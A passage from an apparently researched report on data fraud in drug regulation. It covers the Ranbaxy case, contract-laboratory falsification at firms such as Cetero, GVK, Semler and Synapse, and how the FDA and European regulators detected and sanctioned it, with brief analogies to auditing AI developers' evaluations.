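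The inspectors' Form 483 mentioned only 11 children at one site. Applied replied that it could not recover those children's source data electronically, but had told the system's developers to block further deletions and had obtained a copy of what remained. In September it added that the contractor had acted without consulting Applied, and that Applied had recovered everything except the 11 tests from a backup. Before the deletion, somebody had saved the children's individual answers as PDFs and printed the score reports. In a securities filing quoted in The FDA Group's *Inside the FDA Warning Letter*, the company said it believed it had dealt with the problem by giving the agency detailed paper and video records.

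The FDA found the reply inadequate. Without the data and the audit trails in the original system, it could not verify the results or judge how much any errors had affected them. A PDF lets an inspector add up a child's answers again, but it doesn't show whether anyone changed an answer before saving the file. The agency also wanted more detail on how the company would prevent a repeat.

The timing is suspicious, but the letter does not accuse anyone of hiding anything and gives no reason for the deletion. The FDA rejected the drug at about the same time, but the lost records may not have been the reason. The trial had already missed its main goal in 2023, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA rejects Applied filing for rare disease approval on clinical grounds*. Cooley's *Beware of BIMO* (2025) reports that a shareholder lawsuit followed.

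The case is a good argument for the European rule on independent copies, because one contractor could remove both the scores and the log. If each hospital had downloaded a certified copy as the tests took place, the deletion would have done little harm, and the 11 missing tests could have been compared with the paper.

The same letter describes an error that an intact audit trail might well have missed, because a log can be complete and accurate and still record a figure that was wrong from the start. A supplier had mislabelled the drug's strength, and for about three months in 2021 the hospitals gave children 80 per cent of the intended dose. This affected at least 19 children at one site. Applied told the hospitals about the error in June 2021, yet the trial report it sent the FDA in 2023 listed the protocol doses instead of the doses the children received.

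### What a log cannot prove

Line 1 of Patient 12's log shows that somebody used the account n.lee to enter a score of 36 at 09:14 on 4 March. The line would look the same if the nurse had never met the patient. Audit trails are therefore much better for detecting data that was changed later than data that was made up when first entered. They do make fabrication more laborious, since a forger has to enter each false visit on the right day to leave a plausible log.

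Inspectors therefore still need a second record, often the hospital's own chart, but the FDA does not intend to assess hospitals' electronic health record systems against Part 11. Its Part 11 checks begin when the data enter the sponsor's system, although the sponsor remains responsible for the quality of the data it submits.

A log can support only a modest claim, and a shared password weakens even that, because the account no longer identifies one person. The doctor with the late scores, for example, used a colleague's login. Administrators are a harder problem because they can sometimes edit the log or change the database behind it, as the European guideline acknowledges. Its remedies are to separate their jobs from the trial and to keep encrypted copies for comparison. In April 2026 the FDA ordered one company, Ava Inc., to commission an independent review of its laboratory computers,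 including administrators' rights, passwords and audit trails (FDA, 2026). Such failings seem to be common. *FDA clinical trials in 2026*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists insufficient audit trails among the faults that FDA research inspections most often find, though it gives no count.

Staff can also do the dishonest part of the work where there is no audit trail, as with the hidden spreadsheet at the Indian laboratory Semler, or destroy the original, as with the overwritten files at Ranbaxy. *Data Integrity and Data Quality Issues in Abbreviated New Drug Applications* (Ren, 2026) describes a bioequivalence study of this kind, in which the laboratory dosed two groups of volunteers a week apart. The generic drug reached nearly three times the peak level of the brand-name product in one group and about a third of it in the other. Reviewers suspected that somebody had swapped samples between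 the groups. FDA inspectors then found a notebook listing pairs of volunteers whose blood results were almost identical, and the agency eventually refused to accept any of the laboratory's studies. An audit trail on the measuring instrument could have shown when it analysed each tube, but not whose blood the tube contained.

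## The Ranbaxy case

Ranbaxy Laboratories was India's largest maker of generic drugs and sold its products in more than 100 countries. In May 2013 its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, including making false statements to the FDA, and the company settled for $500 million. Ranbaxy applied for approval with false data it had produced in its own plants, and it held the original records. This differs from cases where a doctor invents patients, in which the sponsor is often a victim too.

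The documented fraud was mostly in manufacturing and laboratory records, and none of the charges concerned patients in a clinical trial. The case is therefore good evidence of how a regulator deals with a dishonest company, but much weaker evidence of how well inspectors catch false patient data.

### An insider's report

Dinesh Thakur, a Ranbaxy executive, says his superior asked him in 2004 to check whether the data the company had filed with regulators around the world was genuine. His team concluded that much of it was not. Members of the board heard the findings and did not act on them. Thakur left the company and in August 2005 wrote to the FDA under a false name.

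FDA inspectors visited Ranbaxy's plant at Paonta Sahib in northern India from 20 to 25 February 2006, six months after Thakur's message. Judge Beryl Howell (2015), in *Ranbaxy Laboratories, Ltd et al v. Burwell et al*, a later lawsuit over two of the company's applications, describes the visit as connected with pending applications, including some for HIV drugs. Officially, it was the kind of visit any applicant might receive, but the inspectors closely examined the records Thakur had warned about.

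Thakur also sued Ranbaxy in 2007 under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over false claims for public money. Eban's (2013) *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling ‘adulterated drugs’* reported that the court kept the suit secret while the government investigated and unsealed it on the day of the guilty plea. CBS News' *Drug manufacturer agrees to $500 million penalty* credits the suit with largely revealing the problems. Thakur received about $48.6 million of the settlement, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty*.

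### False dates and missing samples

A stability test shows how long a drug lasts. The manufacturer keeps samples from a batch at a fixed temperature and humidity, takes some out at set times, such as three, six and nine months, and measures their strength and impurities. The results determine the expiry date.

Suppose a tablet loses one per cent of its original strength each month and must stay above 90 per cent. Tests at three, six and nine months would show 97, 94 and 91 per cent, so the tablet lasts about ten months. If the laboratory instead tests all three samples in month three and reports them under three different dates, every result is 97 per cent. The drug then seems to stop losing strength after month three, and the company can claim a much longer shelf life.

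The United States' *Complaint for Permanent Injunction* (2012) describes this practice at Paonta Sahib and at Batamandi, a neighbouring plant. In many instances, staff had run the tests reported for different months on the same day or within a few days of each other, and they had also run tests weeks or months after the reported dates. Batch records, which document each step in making a drug, carried the signatures or initials of employees who were not in the plant on the dates shown.

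The government could count the false entries at a third plant, Dewas. In at least 19 instances across five applications, Ranbaxy had submitted stability results when no samples existed. In another 110 instances, the laboratory had not tested the samples at the reported times. For at least 89 batches, the tests were between one and 18 months late.

A sample tested late has had longer to decay, so the delay does not necessarily make a drug look better. But the result is useful only if the sample was kept in the right conditions during the delay. According to Corporate Crime Reporter, Ranbaxy admitted in the 2013 plea that it had kept samples in a refrigerator while they waited for testing. Cold usually slows decay, so those results could make a drug look more durable than it was.

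Thakur and other former employees also alleged fraud in bioequivalence studies, saying that staff had tested the brand-name drug in place of Ranbaxy's copy. If volunteers take the brand-name drug both times, the two sets of blood results will match closely and the study will pass. The blood measurements and their audit trails can all be genuine, so to detect the swap an inspector would have to analyse leftover capsules from the study or find a record of someone buying and repackaging the brand-name drug. The government's complaint does not allege bioequivalence fraud, and none of the felony counts described in Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013) concerns it. The alleged bioequivalence fraud therefore has much less official support than the stability fraud.

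### Two years of letters and audits

After the 2006 visit to Paonta Sahib, the inspectors reported incomplete laboratory records and an inadequate stability programme. Ranbaxy said it had a handwritten master list of every sample in its storage chambers. The inspectors had asked for the sample logbook but had never seen such a list. In a warning letter of 15 June 2006, the FDA said it would recommend withholding approval of new applications naming the plant as manufacturer until the company corrected the problems.

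Ranbaxy hired the consulting firm Parexel to audit its work. When the FDA asked for the audit reports, the company refused, arguing that employees would be less candid with auditors if the reports went to a regulator. The FDA answered that its policy of not requesting companies' own audits did not cover audits by outsiders, and that it routinely received those. Ranbaxy handed over reports on its stability data in July 2007, but still withheld the Parexel audits as legally privileged. By then a criminal investigation was under way. Ranbaxy lost one application over the dispute, for the antibiotic clarithromycin.

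Ranbaxy had reason to keep its audits private, since prosecutors could have used an honest one against it. But private audits gave the FDA no reason to trust the company's data, and Ranbaxy kept presenting them as proof of reform. An AI developer that hired outside auditors and withheld their reports under legal privilege would put a regulator in the same position.

Meanwhile, the FDA was undermining its own sanction. The first generic company to challenge a brand-name drug's patent can win 180 days without competition from other generics, which can be worth several hundred million dollars. It normally loses this right if it fails to get "tentative approval" within 30 months. Tentative approval means that the application meets the FDA's requirements, but a patent or another company's exclusive rights still block sales. Ranbaxy's deadline for tamsulosin, a prostate drug, was 20 June 2007,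 and its lawyers threatened to sue two days before.

The FDA's generic drug office granted tentative approval despite the hold on Paonta Sahib. By June 2008 it had done the same for four more Ranbaxy drugs, including valsartan, the blood-pressure drug in the Jikei trial. Staff had copied the justification from one email to the next, a process Howell compared to a child's game of telephone. The agency did not revisit these decisions until 2014, when competitors were ready to sell their own versions. It then rescinded two of the approvals. Howell ruled that it had the power to do so, but wrote that its practices "raise grave concerns".

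### Closing the border

FDA inspectors went to Dewas in January and February 2008, and to Batamandi in March. Ranbaxy had presented Batamandi as a new plant. The inspectors found that it shared production and quality managers with Paonta Sahib, which also did some of Batamandi's testing. In May the FDA cancelled Batamandi's separate registration and treated it as part of Paonta Sahib. A separate registration could have kept drugs made at Batamandi outside the hold.

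On 16 September 2008 the FDA sent two more warning letters and put all three sites on import alert, which meant it refused their drugs at the American border. The ban covered 30 generic drugs, according to Rediff. The FDA made an exception for ganciclovir capsules, an antiviral, because Ranbaxy was the only supplier. It told the company that a longer-term arrangement would probably require an outside firm to check each batch before release.

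The legal basis for these actions was the good manufacturing practice rules. Under American law, a drug made in violation of those rules is "adulterated" even if nobody shows that the tablets are defective, so the FDA had an easier case to prove than fraud. Five months later, the agency turned to whether the company had lied in its applications.

### The Application Integrity Policy

The Application Integrity Policy (AIP) came out of an earlier scandal. In July 1988 a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives began investigating generic drug companies and the FDA employees who dealt with them. By July 1991 investigators had found that four FDA employees had accepted illegal gratuities from generic companies and that eleven companies had falsified data in their applications, according to the FDA's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991). The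 lawyer Jeffrey Gibbs (2005) recalls that congressional hearings and prosecutions followed and that the affair badly damaged the FDA's credibility.

The policy, which took effect on 10 September 1991, addresses a weakness in ordinary review. A reviewer can judge whether a reported strength of 91 per cent is good enough, but not whether anybody measured it. If a company has lied in one application, the reviewer has less reason to believe the numbers in its others, and analysing them may be a waste of time.

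The FDA can invoke its Application Integrity Policy when a company commits a wrongful act that raises significant questions about the reliability of its data. Such acts can include bribing an official or making an untrue statement of a material fact, meaning one that could reasonably be expected to affect the FDA's decision. The FDA does not have to prove that every application contains a lie, and it does not need a court's permission, since the policy governs the agency's own reviews.

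Once it invokes the policy, the FDA stops the scientific review of the affected applications and begins a validity assessment. It inspects the company, compares the applications with the underlying records and studies the company's internal reviews to find out how far the false data spread. It can then refuse pending applications and move to withdraw existing approvals.

Before the FDA will resume its reviews, a company must find out what happened, normally with an outside expert, and remove the people responsible from positions of authority over the work. It must also correct or withdraw the unreliable applications and write a corrective action operating plan describing how it will keep false data out in future. The FDA usually inspects to see whether the plan is working. If it is satisfied, it resumes its reviews, but this does not guarantee approval.

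The FDA (2009) invoked the policy against Paonta Sahib in a letter to Ranbaxy's chief executive on 25 February. The letter cited untrue statements, such as stability results, in pending and approved applications. Karst (2009), in *Ranbaxy's Manufacturing Woes Deepen; FDA Invokes AIP Against Paonta Sahib Facility*, called the FDA's decision an "unusual step". The decision froze every Ranbaxy application that contained data from the plant.

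The policy can also hold up applications that appear to be honest. Two of the frozen applications were for valganciclovir, another antiviral, and esomeprazole, a stomach drug. The FDA eventually assessed audits of both and found no apparent untrue statements, in August 2012 for valganciclovir and November 2014 for esomeprazole. By then, the freeze had lasted about three and a half years for the first and more than five and a half for the second. A freeze this broad is hard on a company's honest employees and on patients who would benefit from a cheaper drug, but it also gives management a strong reason to stop fraud in one plant before it affects everything that relies on that plant's data.

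### The consent decree

The FDA told Ranbaxy about its concerns over the Dewas data in April 2011. On 25 January 2012 the Justice Department sued the company and filed a settlement that it had already accepted. The settlement was a consent decree, which becomes a court order, so breaking it can be contempt of court. Ranbaxy neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Consent Decree of Permanent Injunction* (2012) barred drugs made at Ranbaxy's main Indian plants from the American market until the plants met manufacturing standards. Much of the rest of the decree deals with data. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories* calls it "unprecedented in its scope".

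Ranbaxy had to hire an outside data integrity expert with no other personal or financial ties to the company. The expert reviewed the period when the false data arose, interviewed current employees and tried to reach former ones, and identified the managers in charge at the time. The expert then audited the applications one by one. The FDA had to approve the plans for this work and received every report at the same time as Ranbaxy. The expert could meet the FDA without the company present and had to report any dispute with the company to the agency within 15 days. Under these terms, Ranbaxy could no longer decide what the regulator saw, as it had with the auditor it paid in 2006 and 2007.

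Ranbaxy had to create an internal Office of Data Reliability in the United States. Its head reported directly to the managing director and could block any application. Before each submission, the office audited the data, reviewed the audit trail and collected certificates from the employees who had produced or processed the data. The head also had to certify that the data were accurate and complete in all material respects. If the head recommended dismissing an employee or withdrawing an application, the FDA had to be told within five days. Ranbaxy also had to run a telephone line for employees who wanted to report problems anonymously, which might have helped someone in Thakur's position.

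Ranbaxy had to withdraw any application that contained an untrue statement, even if the drug itself was good. The exception was for Paonta Sahib data that the company had replaced before the FDA's letter of February 2009. Any application that the expert had not audited within four years would also lapse, so the company could not gain by delaying the audits. By August 2012 the FDA had withdrawn 27 of Ranbaxy's generic applications at the company's request (Gaffney, 2012, *Citing Consent Decree, Ranbaxy Withdraws Dozens of Generic Drug Registrations*).

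Under the decree, Ranbaxy would owe up to $3 million for each further untrue statement, with a ceiling of $30 million a year. The FDA could inspect the named plants without notice, and Ranbaxy paid for the inspections at $87.57 an hour for each inspector. The company could ask the court to end the decree after five years of continuous compliance. The decree excluded Ranbaxy's application for atorvastatin, the generic version of the cholesterol drug Lipitor, from the data audits.

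### The guilty plea and what followed

On 13 May 2013 Ranbaxy USA, a subsidiary, pleaded guilty to distributing adulterated drugs, failing to file required reports and making false statements to the FDA. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013) lists $150 million in criminal fines and forfeiture and $350 million to settle civil claims. This was the largest drug safety settlement with a generic manufacturer up to then.

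The false statements were in the annual reports for 2006 and 2007 and were about the dates of stability tests. The company also admitted that it kept selling a drug after it failed purity tests. Corporate Crime Reporter gives the example of a batch of Sotret, an acne drug, that stayed on sale for 13 months after failing a test. The government did not claim that any of the drugs had harmed anyone.

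The company bore most of the punishment. Two of the three executives named in the decree, including the managing director, had taken up their posts after the conduct the government alleged. Naming them made them responsible for correcting the problems but could do little to deter the managers who had been there before.

The problems continued after the decree. Inspectors listed faults at Mohali, another Indian plant, in September and December 2012, according to the FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma*. The FDA barred Mohali from making drugs for the American market in September 2013, and did the same to a fourth plant, Toansa, in January 2014. Inspectors later also found that staff had overwritten raw data files. Overwriting does more damage than backdating because it destroys the first result. A laboratory can then repeat a failed test until it passes, and inspectors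 have nothing to compare with the final figure.

The later findings show that the reforms had not reached all of Ranbaxy's plants by then. They do not prove that the decree failed to deter fraud, because some of these faults may have dated from before it and inspectors were looking at the company much more closely than before. Sun Pharma, another Indian company, completed its purchase of Ranbaxy in March 2015 and could resume operations at Mohali in 2017. The FDA sent Sun Pharma a non-compliance letter about the same plant in May 2023.

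### Was the FDA too slow?

More than seven years passed between the first inspection at Paonta Sahib and the guilty plea. For the first 31 months, the United States continued to allow imports of the plant's existing products.

The FDA had reasons for caution, since cutting off an effective drug because of problems with its paperwork can also hurt patients. Ranbaxy supplied many cheap medicines, was the only source of at least one, and made HIV drugs for an American aid programme. In 2009 the agency said it had no evidence that the company's marketed drugs fell short of quality specifications.

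A felony conviction also needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the FDA usually has to offer a company a hearing before it can withdraw an approved drug. Ranbaxy had an innocent explanation for most findings, and one of its consultants blamed some discrepancies on communication barriers between staff and inspectors. Showing that 110 reported tests had not taken place on time required comparing each report with the laboratory's records in another country, while the company withheld its audits.

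These arguments explain the length of the criminal case better than the delay at the border. The FDA can refuse imports if the manufacturing methods merely appear to break the rules, a far lower standard than criminal proof, and its inspectors had found serious faults in 2006. The agency's own tests had found that certain drugs from Paonta Sahib lost much of their strength within about three to six months of release, as it told the company in the 2006 warning letter. That finding is hard to reconcile with its reassurance in 2009. Concern about supply could justify exceptions for particular drugs, as it later did for ganciclovir, but it did not require the FDA to keep admitting the rest. The mistaken tentative approvals are harder still to defend, since nobody gave patients' needs as the reason for them.

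### What carries over to trials, and what doesn't

The inspectors' work mattered once they knew where to look. They compared reported dates with laboratory records, looked for samples that should have existed and found signatures of people who were not there. They would check a clinic's appointment book the same way. Thakur could tell the FDA which records to distrust, which an inspector on an ordinary five-day visit would have had to work out alone. It is impossible to know whether routine inspections would eventually have exposed the fraud, but the FDA had approved Ranbaxy drugs for years before Thakur wrote to the agency.

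Stability fraud is also easier to check than trial fraud, so the Ranbaxy inspectors had better evidence available than most GCP inspectors do. The FDA could measure the strength of a Ranbaxy tablet, and inspectors can see whether a factory's storage chamber is full or empty. The FDA cannot repeat a patient's visit to a clinic, and a clinic that invented patients may still have tidy files.

Like Ranbaxy, however, and unlike the sponsor of a large trial, an AI developer usually holds the only original records of its tests. An outside tester could rerun an AI evaluation if the developer had saved the model and the settings, much as the FDA could retest a tablet. But the tester would first have to know which evaluations the developer had run, and an employee may be the only person willing to tell them.

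## Falsified studies at contract laboratories

Ranbaxy falsified records for its own drugs, but many companies buy their bioequivalence studies from a CRO. One CRO may work for dozens of companies, so false data from a single laboratory can end up in hundreds of applications. Between 2010 and 2025, regulators found problems of this kind at Cetero Research in Houston and at four Indian firms: GVK Biosciences, Semler Research, Synapse Labs and Raptim Research.

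### How the false data came to light

Before a laboratory can measure a drug in blood, a technician has to extract it from each sample and record the time. At Cetero, FDA inspectors compared those times with the electronic log of staff key cards. According to the Form 483 that the FDA (2010) issued after a five-day visit in May 2010, there were at least 1,900 instances between April 2005 and June 2009 in which the technician named on the record entered the building only after the extraction had supposedly begun.

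Cashton Briscoe, a Cetero employee who ran one of the instruments that measure drugs in blood, had alerted the inspectors. He complained to the company in April 2009 and phoned the FDA in June, according to *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market*, a ProPublica investigation reprinted by Scientific American. Each batch of samples includes control samples of known concentration, and if the instrument misreads them, the chemist has to stop, document the failure and start again. Cetero paid its Houston chemists by the number of batches they completed, and Briscoe had photographs as evidence that some were swapping control samples between batches. Cetero said that six chemists had misreported dates to claim pay for weekend hours they hadn't worked, according to CenterWatch's *Cetero says FDA's actions 'difficult to understand'*, which could be true alongside Briscoe's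 account.

Cetero Research (2011) also stressed that it had reported the problem to the FDA itself. It did, but within days of Briscoe's call.

At GVK, staff falsified electrocardiograms (ECGs), traces of the heart's electrical activity that they were supposed to take as volunteers checked out of the clinic. French inspectors visited the Hyderabad clinic from 19 to 23 May 2014 and examined nine studies that included ECGs. Staff had submitted one person's trace for several volunteers, according to FDAnews' *700 Drugs Face Suspension in EU Over GVK Biosciences Flap*. Traces differ from person to person, so inspectors can recognise a copy by comparing them. At least ten people took part in the falsification between July 2008 and 2013, according to *Data Integrity*, an article on a website about manufacturing standards.

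In the autumn of 2015, FDA inspectors in Bangalore found a spreadsheet on the server of Semler, a contract laboratory, that recorded the substitution of volunteers' blood samples. Semler's staff, or someone else with access to its computers, had left it there. For one study, it paired volunteers 41 to 60 with 20 lower-numbered volunteers. The inspectors asked Semler to plot the drug's concentration over time for each pair, and the two curves were almost identical in all 20. People absorb and clear the same drug at different speeds, so luck could explain one close match but not 20.

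Semler replied that it had measured some of the samples a second time and got consistent results, which it thought ruled out substitution. But a substituted sample would also give consistent results when measured twice. In a lawsuit against the FDA in January 2018, Semler claimed that a rogue employee working with a rival firm had planted the spreadsheet while colleagues were at lunch (Brennan, 2018, *A Rogue CRO Employee, a Suspect Spreadsheet, and now a $50m Lawsuit*). A planted spreadsheet would not explain why the blood curves matched. Semler also told the court that an independent audit had found no evidence of manipulation. According to the FDA's letter of April 2016, the audit had found no direct evidence of substitution, but it had found the same suspicious patterns and could not explain them physiologically. The World Health Organization, which inspected Semler separately, thought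 that several employees at different levels must have cooperated, according to Pharmafile.

The FDA's case against Synapse came from data that companies had already submitted. In one study, the ratio of the generic to the brand-name drug varied naturally among the first half of the volunteers, then stayed close to 1 for the second half. In a study of an iron product, Synapse dosed four groups of volunteers a few days apart. The FDA calculated these ratios for total exposure to iron:

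| Group | Generic divided by brand-name |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 0.83 |

With only the first three groups, the study failed because the average ratio was 1.25 and the upper end of its confidence interval was 1.34, above the usual limit. With all four groups, it passed. If the groups were equal in size, adding the fourth would lower the average to about 1.13. Differences this large between the groups would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. That doesn't prove that anyone invented the fourth group's results, and the FDA wrote only that it remained concerned about possible manipulation.

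Another Synapse study passed only because the laboratory had replaced valid results with new measurements. Synapse blamed an error in processing the original samples, but the supposed error had affected only samples taken around the drug's peak and had spared other volunteers' samples from the same batch. Synapse was also selective when it disputed that two volunteers' curves overlapped. It cited a difference of 183 per cent at the last time point, where both readings were too low to measure reliably, but the curves were within 20 per cent of each other at 13 of the 15 reliable points.

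Raptim tested products on pieces of donated human skin. *FDA uncovers ‘significant’ data integrity concerns at Indian CRO* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports that, after several inspections between 2019 and 2023, the FDA concluded that the firm appeared to have reused samples from one donor and recorded them as coming from different donors in a separate study. Ren, an FDA official, describes a very similar case without naming the laboratory. Donor 15 in one study and donor 8 in another had nearly the same curve, and the two studies supported applications from different companies. Neither company would normally see the other's data, so apart from the laboratory, only the FDA could compare the curves.

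### Who answers for a study somebody else ran

Sponsors are responsible for dealing with falsified data from contract laboratories, as the FDA reminds companies on its page of drug notices, *Notifications on Data Integrity*. After the Cetero inspections, the agency told companies that they had to deal with the consequences for their own studies.

Sponsors are supposed to audit the laboratories they hire, but those audits can miss fraud. Synapse told the FDA that sponsors and independent monitors had audited its quality system and reported no critical findings. The FDA did not accept this as an excuse. Clean audits should not reassure sponsors much either, because an auditor checking one client's study sees only that study's files, which can look in order.

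Sponsors therefore often hear about the fraud from the regulator. Banner Pharmacaps, which made ibuprofen capsules sold by an American grocery company, said the FDA first alerted it to the problems at Cetero in August 2011, more than two years after Briscoe's complaint. Banner repeated its study at another firm, and the FDA had the new data by January 2012. Cetero says it phoned its clients when it first discovered the misconduct, so some may have known earlier. Max Schwarz, an Australian cancer doctor whose patients' blood had gone to Cetero for a study of a brain cancer drug, learned about the problem from a reporter.

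The FDA had trouble tracing the data too. Most of the applications it held were on paper, and it had to ask drug companies which of their key studies Cetero had worked on.

Holding sponsors responsible gives them a reason to choose laboratories carefully, since a company that could blame its contractor could hire the cheapest one without checking its work. However, a company that audits well and is still deceived pays as much as one that never audited. Sponsors can try to recover the money. *EU Regulators Concerned About Drug Data Fraud by Indian Company* (Gaffney, 2014) reports that GVK offered to redo studies or refund its customers. Semler said it faced claims of $20 million from former clients. But a contractor caught falsifying data may go bankrupt before it can pay. Cetero filed for bankruptcy in 2012, and its successor did the same the next year.

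The FDA now asks even more of medical device makers. In a notice that Lachman Consultants' *Data Integrity in Device Submissions* (2026) dates to 25 June 2026, it reported an increase in unreliable data from outside testing facilities. The notice, also titled *Notifications on Data Integrity*, links to letters to three Chinese firms: CCIC Huatongwei in Suzhou, a testing institute of Soochow University, and Mid-Link in Tianjin. The FDA determined that each had, on several occasions, copied results from another study or created false or otherwise invalid data, and it will reject all their studies until they fix the problems. It also reminded device makers to verify all test results independently before submitting them. Taken literally, that could mean paying for many tests twice. For drugs, the latest firm on Ren's list of FDA notifications, from April 2026, is Raptim.

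### Repeating every study

When the FDA rejects a laboratory's work, it usually rejects all of it. After the Semler inspection, it required companies to repeat their studies at another firm, including those for drugs already on sale (FDA's *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies*, 2016). It did the same after Synapse and Raptim. Under the FDA's *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies* (2024), makers of generics tested at Synapse had 30 days to choose between repeating the work, normally within a year, and withdrawing the product.

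In the meantime, the FDA changes the generic's rating to "BX". Doctors can still prescribe the drug, but the agency no longer recommends that pharmacists automatically substitute it for the brand-name product. That hurts the generic company, because many generics reach patients through substitution. Patients can look up the rating but can't tell from it whether Synapse tested the drug, since many drugs are rated BX for other reasons and the FDA treats the names of a company's contractors as confidential.

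The FDA rejected all of Synapse's studies after identifying problems in five of them. Synapse argued that its own software had found no overlapping curves in any other study submitted to the agency. The FDA did not accept this argument, partly because Synapse still maintained that it had conducted the five suspect studies properly. A search for overlapping curves would also miss other kinds of manipulation, such as replacing valid results with better ones. This reasoning is similar to that of the Application Integrity Policy.

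A single finding can therefore be very expensive. Each repeat study needs a new laboratory and new volunteers, who take a drug only to replace another laboratory's unreliable data.

The EU treats the product more harshly, suspending approvals that have no other supporting data. After GVK, around 700 forms and strengths of medicines faced suspension, while about 300 others stayed on sale because their makers had data from elsewhere, according to EMA's *GVK Biosciences* (2015). (Each strength of a tablet counts separately, so the number of different drugs was much smaller.) The Semler case led to 136 recommended suspensions, according to FDAnews' *EMA Suspends 136 Drugs Due to Flawed Bioequivalence Studies*. After Spanish inspectors examined Synapse, EMA reviewed more than 400 medicines and found that most lacked adequate data. National authorities can delay a suspension if patients have no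 good alternative, for up to two years in the Synapse case (EMA's *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd*, 2024).

The FDA was more selective with Cetero. About 100 drugs on the American market, 81 of them generics, had relied at least partly on the Houston laboratory. FDA's *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies* set final terms that depended on the date of the study. Companies had to repeat studies from April 2005 to February 2008, or reanalyse the stored blood if it was still usable. For studies from March 2008 to August 2009, an independent auditor could instead check all of Cetero's work against the raw electronic files. The FDA accepted later studies as they were, because in September 2009 Cetero had ordered staff to stop one kind of misconduct. That concession is hard to understand, because FDA inspectors had found continuing deficiencies as late as December 2010.

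The selective approach was also slow. A year after the FDA settled the terms, it had received submissions for 53 drugs and finished reviewing 21. It had taken none off the market, whereas the European agency had pulled seven. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, argued that the risk to patients was low and that repeat studies and withdrawals also carried risks. The completed reviews had found no difference between any generic and its original, which supports her argument. But the FDA published neither the reviews nor its risk assessment, and some manufacturers had withdrawn their drugs instead of sending new data, so the 21 may not have been typical. David Kessler, a former head of the agency, said the FDA might be right but that without the reviews the public had only "a black box".

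### The dispute over GVK

GVK argued that the forged ECGs were unrelated to the blood measurements on which the approvals rested. The French inspection had covered only the clinic, not the laboratory in the same complex that analysed the blood, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *French regulator raises concerns over Indian CRO studies* (2014). The European committee answered that the same employees did other critical work in the studies, as GVK acknowledged in a statement quoted in domain-b's *EU regulators disapprove GVK Bio's clinical trials* (2014). Clinic staff give the volunteers their doses and collect their blood. Someone willing to copy an ECG could also put the wrong name on a tube, and the laboratory would measure the blood accurately without detecting the switch.

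Germany suspended affected medicines in December 2014, and the European Medicines Agency recommended suspension throughout the EU in January 2015. The makers of seven medicines asked for a re-examination, and the agency's committee cleared one of them. The European Commission made the decision binding in July.

By then the Indian government was defending GVK. It threatened to involve the World Trade Organization, according to RAPS's *Asia Regulatory Roundup*, and in August it postponed trade agreement talks with the EU that were due to resume that month. Its commerce ministry argued that most of the drugs had been on the European market for years without adverse reports (Business Standard). Pharmexcil, an Indian industry body, estimated the likely loss of business at about $1.2 billion, according to Business Today (2015).

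Nobody had shown any harm, as both the ministry and the European agency said, but a lack of reported harm is weak evidence that a generic works properly. If a blood-pressure tablet delivers only 70 per cent of the intended dose, the patient's blood pressure rises gradually and the doctor will probably blame the disease. European rules also require a company to show that its generic is equivalent to the original, and a company whose only study came from GVK could no longer do that. GVK had a stronger argument, which was that no inspector had reported false blood results. Whether 700 suspensions were proportionate depends on how much forgery in one kind of record should reduce trust in the others. At least ten people had forged records over five years, so it is reasonable to reduce that trust a lot. The suspensions also took effect 15 months after the inspection, and companies could avoid them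 by producing other data. That delay was reasonable for a gap in the evidence, but it would have been far too long if regulators had believed the drugs were hurting people.

### The cases nobody found

These files cover only the frauds that regulators detected, and the firms' own defences suggest that inspectors miss a lot. Semler said the FDA had inspected its facilities six times in connection with drugs that the agency went on to approve. Synapse pointed out that several regulators, including the FDA, had inspected it without detecting false data. Patrick Stone, who led the Cetero inspection, had visited the Houston laboratory many times before. Its records had seemed oddly free of failed tests, but he and his colleagues didn't work out why until Briscoe called. Stone estimated that the FDA looks at perhaps 5 per cent of the paper records from bioequivalence studies, and sometimes 1 per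 cent.

Regulators may also be catching mostly the careless firms. Semler's server held a list of the substitutions, and the copied curves matched almost point for point. A laboratory that kept no list and altered each copied figure by a random few per cent would be much harder to catch.

Ren lists six firms in 14 years. The other two are Panexcell and Synchron, also Indian CROs. The true number of dishonest laboratories would be about seven if the FDA catches nine in ten of them, and about 60 if it catches one in ten. The case files would look the same either way, so narrowing that range would require checking studies that nobody had reason to suspect.

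## Invented data at single trial sites and what journals printed

A dishonest laboratory can spoil hundreds of applications, while a dishonest doctor usually spoils a small part of one trial. The sponsor is normally the victim of the doctor's fraud, because it has paid for patients who never took the drug. It therefore has a reason to check, and it sends its own staff to the sites long before a regulator arrives. False data that the staff and the inspectors miss can end up supporting an approved drug or appearing in a medical journal, whose editors do not visit trial sites.

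### Patients without the disease

Robert Fiddes, a family doctor in southern California, gave up his practice for better-paid work running trials for drug companies. Some of the patients he reported in the 1990s did not exist, and others did not have the disease under study. According to California Healthline's *'60 Minutes' Reports on Research Fraud*, he put people without high blood pressure into a blood-pressure study and falsified data so that people without arthritis could join an arthritis study. He also let a patient take an experimental prostate drug despite a heart condition that made it very risky. Pink Sheet's *FDA Re-evaluating Drug Data Generated By Fraudulent Clinical Investigator* reported that the FDA later had to re-examine the data on products he had tested.

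Real people with false diagnoses are harder to detect than invented ones. They can sign consent forms, keep appointments and give blood, so an inspector may need a record from before the trial, such as another doctor's notes.

Invented data at a single site often makes a drug look worse. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by ten points more than a placebo in people with high blood pressure and does nothing for anyone else. If a fifth of the patients in each group have normal blood pressure, the measured advantage falls to eight points. But the fraud helps a sponsor who wants to show that a new drug is as safe as an old one, because people who don't take the tablets have no side effects from either drug.

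### The largest site in the Ketek trial

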